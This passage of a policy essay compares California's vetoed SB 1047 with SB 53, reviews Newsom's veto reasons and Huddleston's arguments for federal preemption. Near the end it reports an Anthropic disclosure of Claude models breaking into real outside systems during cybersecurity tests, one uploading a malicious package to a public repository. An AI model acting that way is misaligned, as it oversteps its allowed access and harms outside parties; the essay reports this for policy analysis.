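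This argument is persuasive if the model could help someone cause mass casualties, but less so if the model makes cyberattacks somewhat easier and also helps defenders find their own weaknesses. In July 2024, it was unclear whether a developer could cite such benefits in court, and the bill's final text didn't settle the matter. Its list of factors for judging reasonable care omitted a model's benefits, although the list was not exclusive and courts often weigh benefits when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. An explicit instruction to weigh a model's benefits would have answered much of the open-model objection without exempting open models.

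In the 2025 comments, Huddleston made the related argument that state AI rules fall hardest on smaller companies, but no statement by her about open models under SB 1047 has been found.

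## What did the veto decide, and what has Huddleston argued since?

Newsom's veto on 29 September 2024 effectively ended SB 1047. Overriding it required two-thirds of each house, and the bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of that. But Newsom did not rule out state regulation of frontier AI, and a year later he signed a milder law by the same senator.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether they used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

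These objections support different laws, and Newsom didn't choose between them. A safety law should cover more models if small ones can be as dangerous as large ones. But if the danger depends on how a model is used, the law should perhaps regulate users and leave most developers alone.

Newsom's worry about smaller models has held up fairly well, given Kaplan's figures for the Claude models of 2026, although those are general-purpose models and he was thinking of specialized ones.

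The objection about use is weaker. Newsom complained that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. But SB 1047's duties fell on the developer, so a company that used a covered model to sort its email would have had none. A law based on the high-risk settings Newsom described could also easily miss the disasters that the bill was about, because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is not using AI in such a setting.

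Newsom's other main complaint was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", which roughly means using measured trends to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. That was a reasonable request for a law with a fixed threshold, but it was hard to meet in 2024, when few if any models had passed that threshold. The tests required by SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence. Newsom pointed to work already under way, including guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and his own administration's study of AI threats to California's infrastructure, but neither required developers to test their models.

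### Where Newsom and Huddleston disagree

Newsom and Huddleston share some concerns. Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, feared the bill would curtail innovation, and wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. In her 2025 comments to the Justice Department, Huddleston warned that regulation is static while technology keeps changing.

Huddleston also prefers rules about particular applications. She thinks the Department of Transportation should handle self-driving cars but should not gain power over chatbots just because they can answer questions about traffic. Her model for a federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which gave the Federal Trade Commission specific powers to deal with a specific harm. She thinks a broad grant of authority over "data" or "AI" could greatly expand the administrative state. Her position is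 fairly close to Newsom's preference for judging AI by its use, although she was writing about federal agencies and he was writing about a state bill.

Newsom and Huddleston disagree about California's role. Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and rejected the idea that the state had no part in regulating risks to national security. OpenAI had argued that such risks were a matter for Congress, according to Communications of the ACM's *California’s AI Act Vetoed*. Huddleston wants interstate rules to come from Washington, "and not California or Texas". That principle is central to her case, and Newsom vetoed the bill without accepting it.

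The Communications of the ACM column took a position between them. It argued that national regulation would be best for risks to national security, but that California should perhaps lead because the Trump administration was less likely than its predecessor to address systemic risks from AI. On that view, the right level of government depends partly on what the federal government is willing to do, a factor that Huddleston's principle does not consider.

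No response by Huddleston to the veto has been found. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback that left AI companies without binding limits, and said any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis was "patently absurd." The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation welcomed the veto but called Newsom's remark about a California-only approach "misguided" and urged Congress to preempt state AI laws.

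### SB 53, the law that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's office lists the group's leaders as Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li and Chayes had opposed SB 1047. The group released its final report on 17 June 2025.

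Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
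| Who has the main duties | Developers of covered models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a risky model | Barred if the risk was unreasonable | Not barred |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
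| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their frontier models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must report incidents, according to a summary published by the California Legislature. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute.

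SB 53 imposes much less liability than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a lab that spent $150 million on computing for a model could have faced a $15 million penalty for a first violation, while SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also has no general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. A developer that honestly publishes a weak safety plan, follows it and reports its incidents on time may comply with SB 53, though someone injured by its model could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

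Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The leading developers had therefore already promised to do much of what it requires, which should keep their extra costs low. The law's main benefit is that companies can no longer quietly drop these promises when a rival gets ahead.

The revenue limit, which MultiState (2025) puts at $500 million, protects smaller companies more directly than SB 1047 did. A startup that raised enough money for a $150 million training run would have had every duty under the vetoed bill, but under SB 53 it would have only the lighter ones until its revenue passed the limit. SB 53 also drops the condition on training cost, so cheaper computing can't exempt a model from the law.

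SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, however, so it has the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047. Most 2026 Claude models would fall below that threshold. Newsom may have found it more acceptable in SB 53 because a badly placed threshold does little damage if crossing it means publishing documents, and much more if crossing it could stop a company from releasing a model.

Huddleston is not known to have commented on SB 53. Her comments to the Justice Department date from mid-September 2025, when the bill was close to final passage, but don't mention it.

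### Huddleston on preemption

Huddleston has written much more about preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. In June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI policy, she supported a moratorium in a Cato blog post, *Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation*. In the September comments, she argued that a moratorium would give Congress time to debate AI policy before a costly patchwork of state laws developed. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI.

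By then the moratorium had failed. According to the Institute for Law and AI, supporters of the moratorium renamed it a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband funding. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

LawAI objected that the provision would have removed nearly all state rules aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". This is the main problem with Huddleston's proposal. If Congress had passed the original version in 2025, it would probably have blocked SB 53 until 2035, whether or not Congress had passed a federal safety law by then. A moratorium also makes it easier for members of Congress who want no AI regulation to delay, since they already have the outcome they want. A shorter ban, or one that ended unless Congress passed a law, would have reduced this problem. Huddleston's comments don't say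 how long a moratorium should last.

Huddleston's advice on data privacy gives some idea of what she wants from a permanent federal AI law. She argues that a federal privacy standard should be "a ceiling not a floor", meaning that states could not add stricter rules. She criticized a 2022 privacy bill for leaving many existing state laws in place. A federal AI law on the same model would displace SB 53 even if the federal rules were weaker.

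President Trump has also called for a single federal standard and issued an executive order toward one in December 2025. In June 2026, a year after Huddleston recommended a pause for debate, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set up a national framework. WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, called the draft the latest attempt at preemption and argued that success would require bipartisan compromise.

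A Cato Institute post from late 2025 argued for legislation over an executive order, which a later president could quickly revoke. It also warned that state rules on how companies develop models could keep a product off the market nationwide. The post's authorship is unconfirmed, so these arguments can't be attributed to Huddleston.

### The 2026 post and the Claude incidents

Huddleston appeared on the Cato Institute's podcast on 12 March 2026, in the episode *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026). The episode description lists a dispute between Anthropic and the federal government, a New York proposal to police the advice chatbots give, and public fears that make restrictive AI policies more popular. It doesn't mention California or quote Huddleston's views.

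Her most direct known statement about catastrophic risk came six months later, in the blog post *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, dated 14 September (Huddleston 2026). According to its summary, "we've found better solutions to the concerns", which balance the risks and let technology progress "without shutting down innovation".

Even if the title is right, it doesn't refute the case for SB 1047. The bill's definition of critical harm included events far less severe than human extinction, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still want developers to test whether their models can help with such an attack.

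Some people in the industry were much more worried than Huddleston. The day after her post, *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) covered an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI development was advancing at an unsafe pace. There is no sign that Huddleston and Amodei were replying to each other.

Anthropic had also just disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems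 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The last of these disclosures came on 9 September, five days before Huddleston's post. The post's title and summary do not mention the incidents, and no other comment by her on them has surfaced.

The incidents are evidence against relying only on laws that punish misuse. Nobody at Anthropic was trying to attack those outside systems, so there was no malicious user to deter. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is near, because human error contributed to them and none is known to have caused damage anywhere near $500 million.

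Anthropic probably would not have had to report the four cases under either SB 1047 or SB 53. SB 1047 would have required a report only if an incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, a standard open to dispute. SB 53 is narrower, covering incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The four cases, as Anthropic described them, probably don't qualify.

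Anthropic published its account anyway, which somewhat supports the view that voluntary practices can work. But under a voluntary system, the public learns only about the accidents that companies choose to disclose and can't tell how many others there were.
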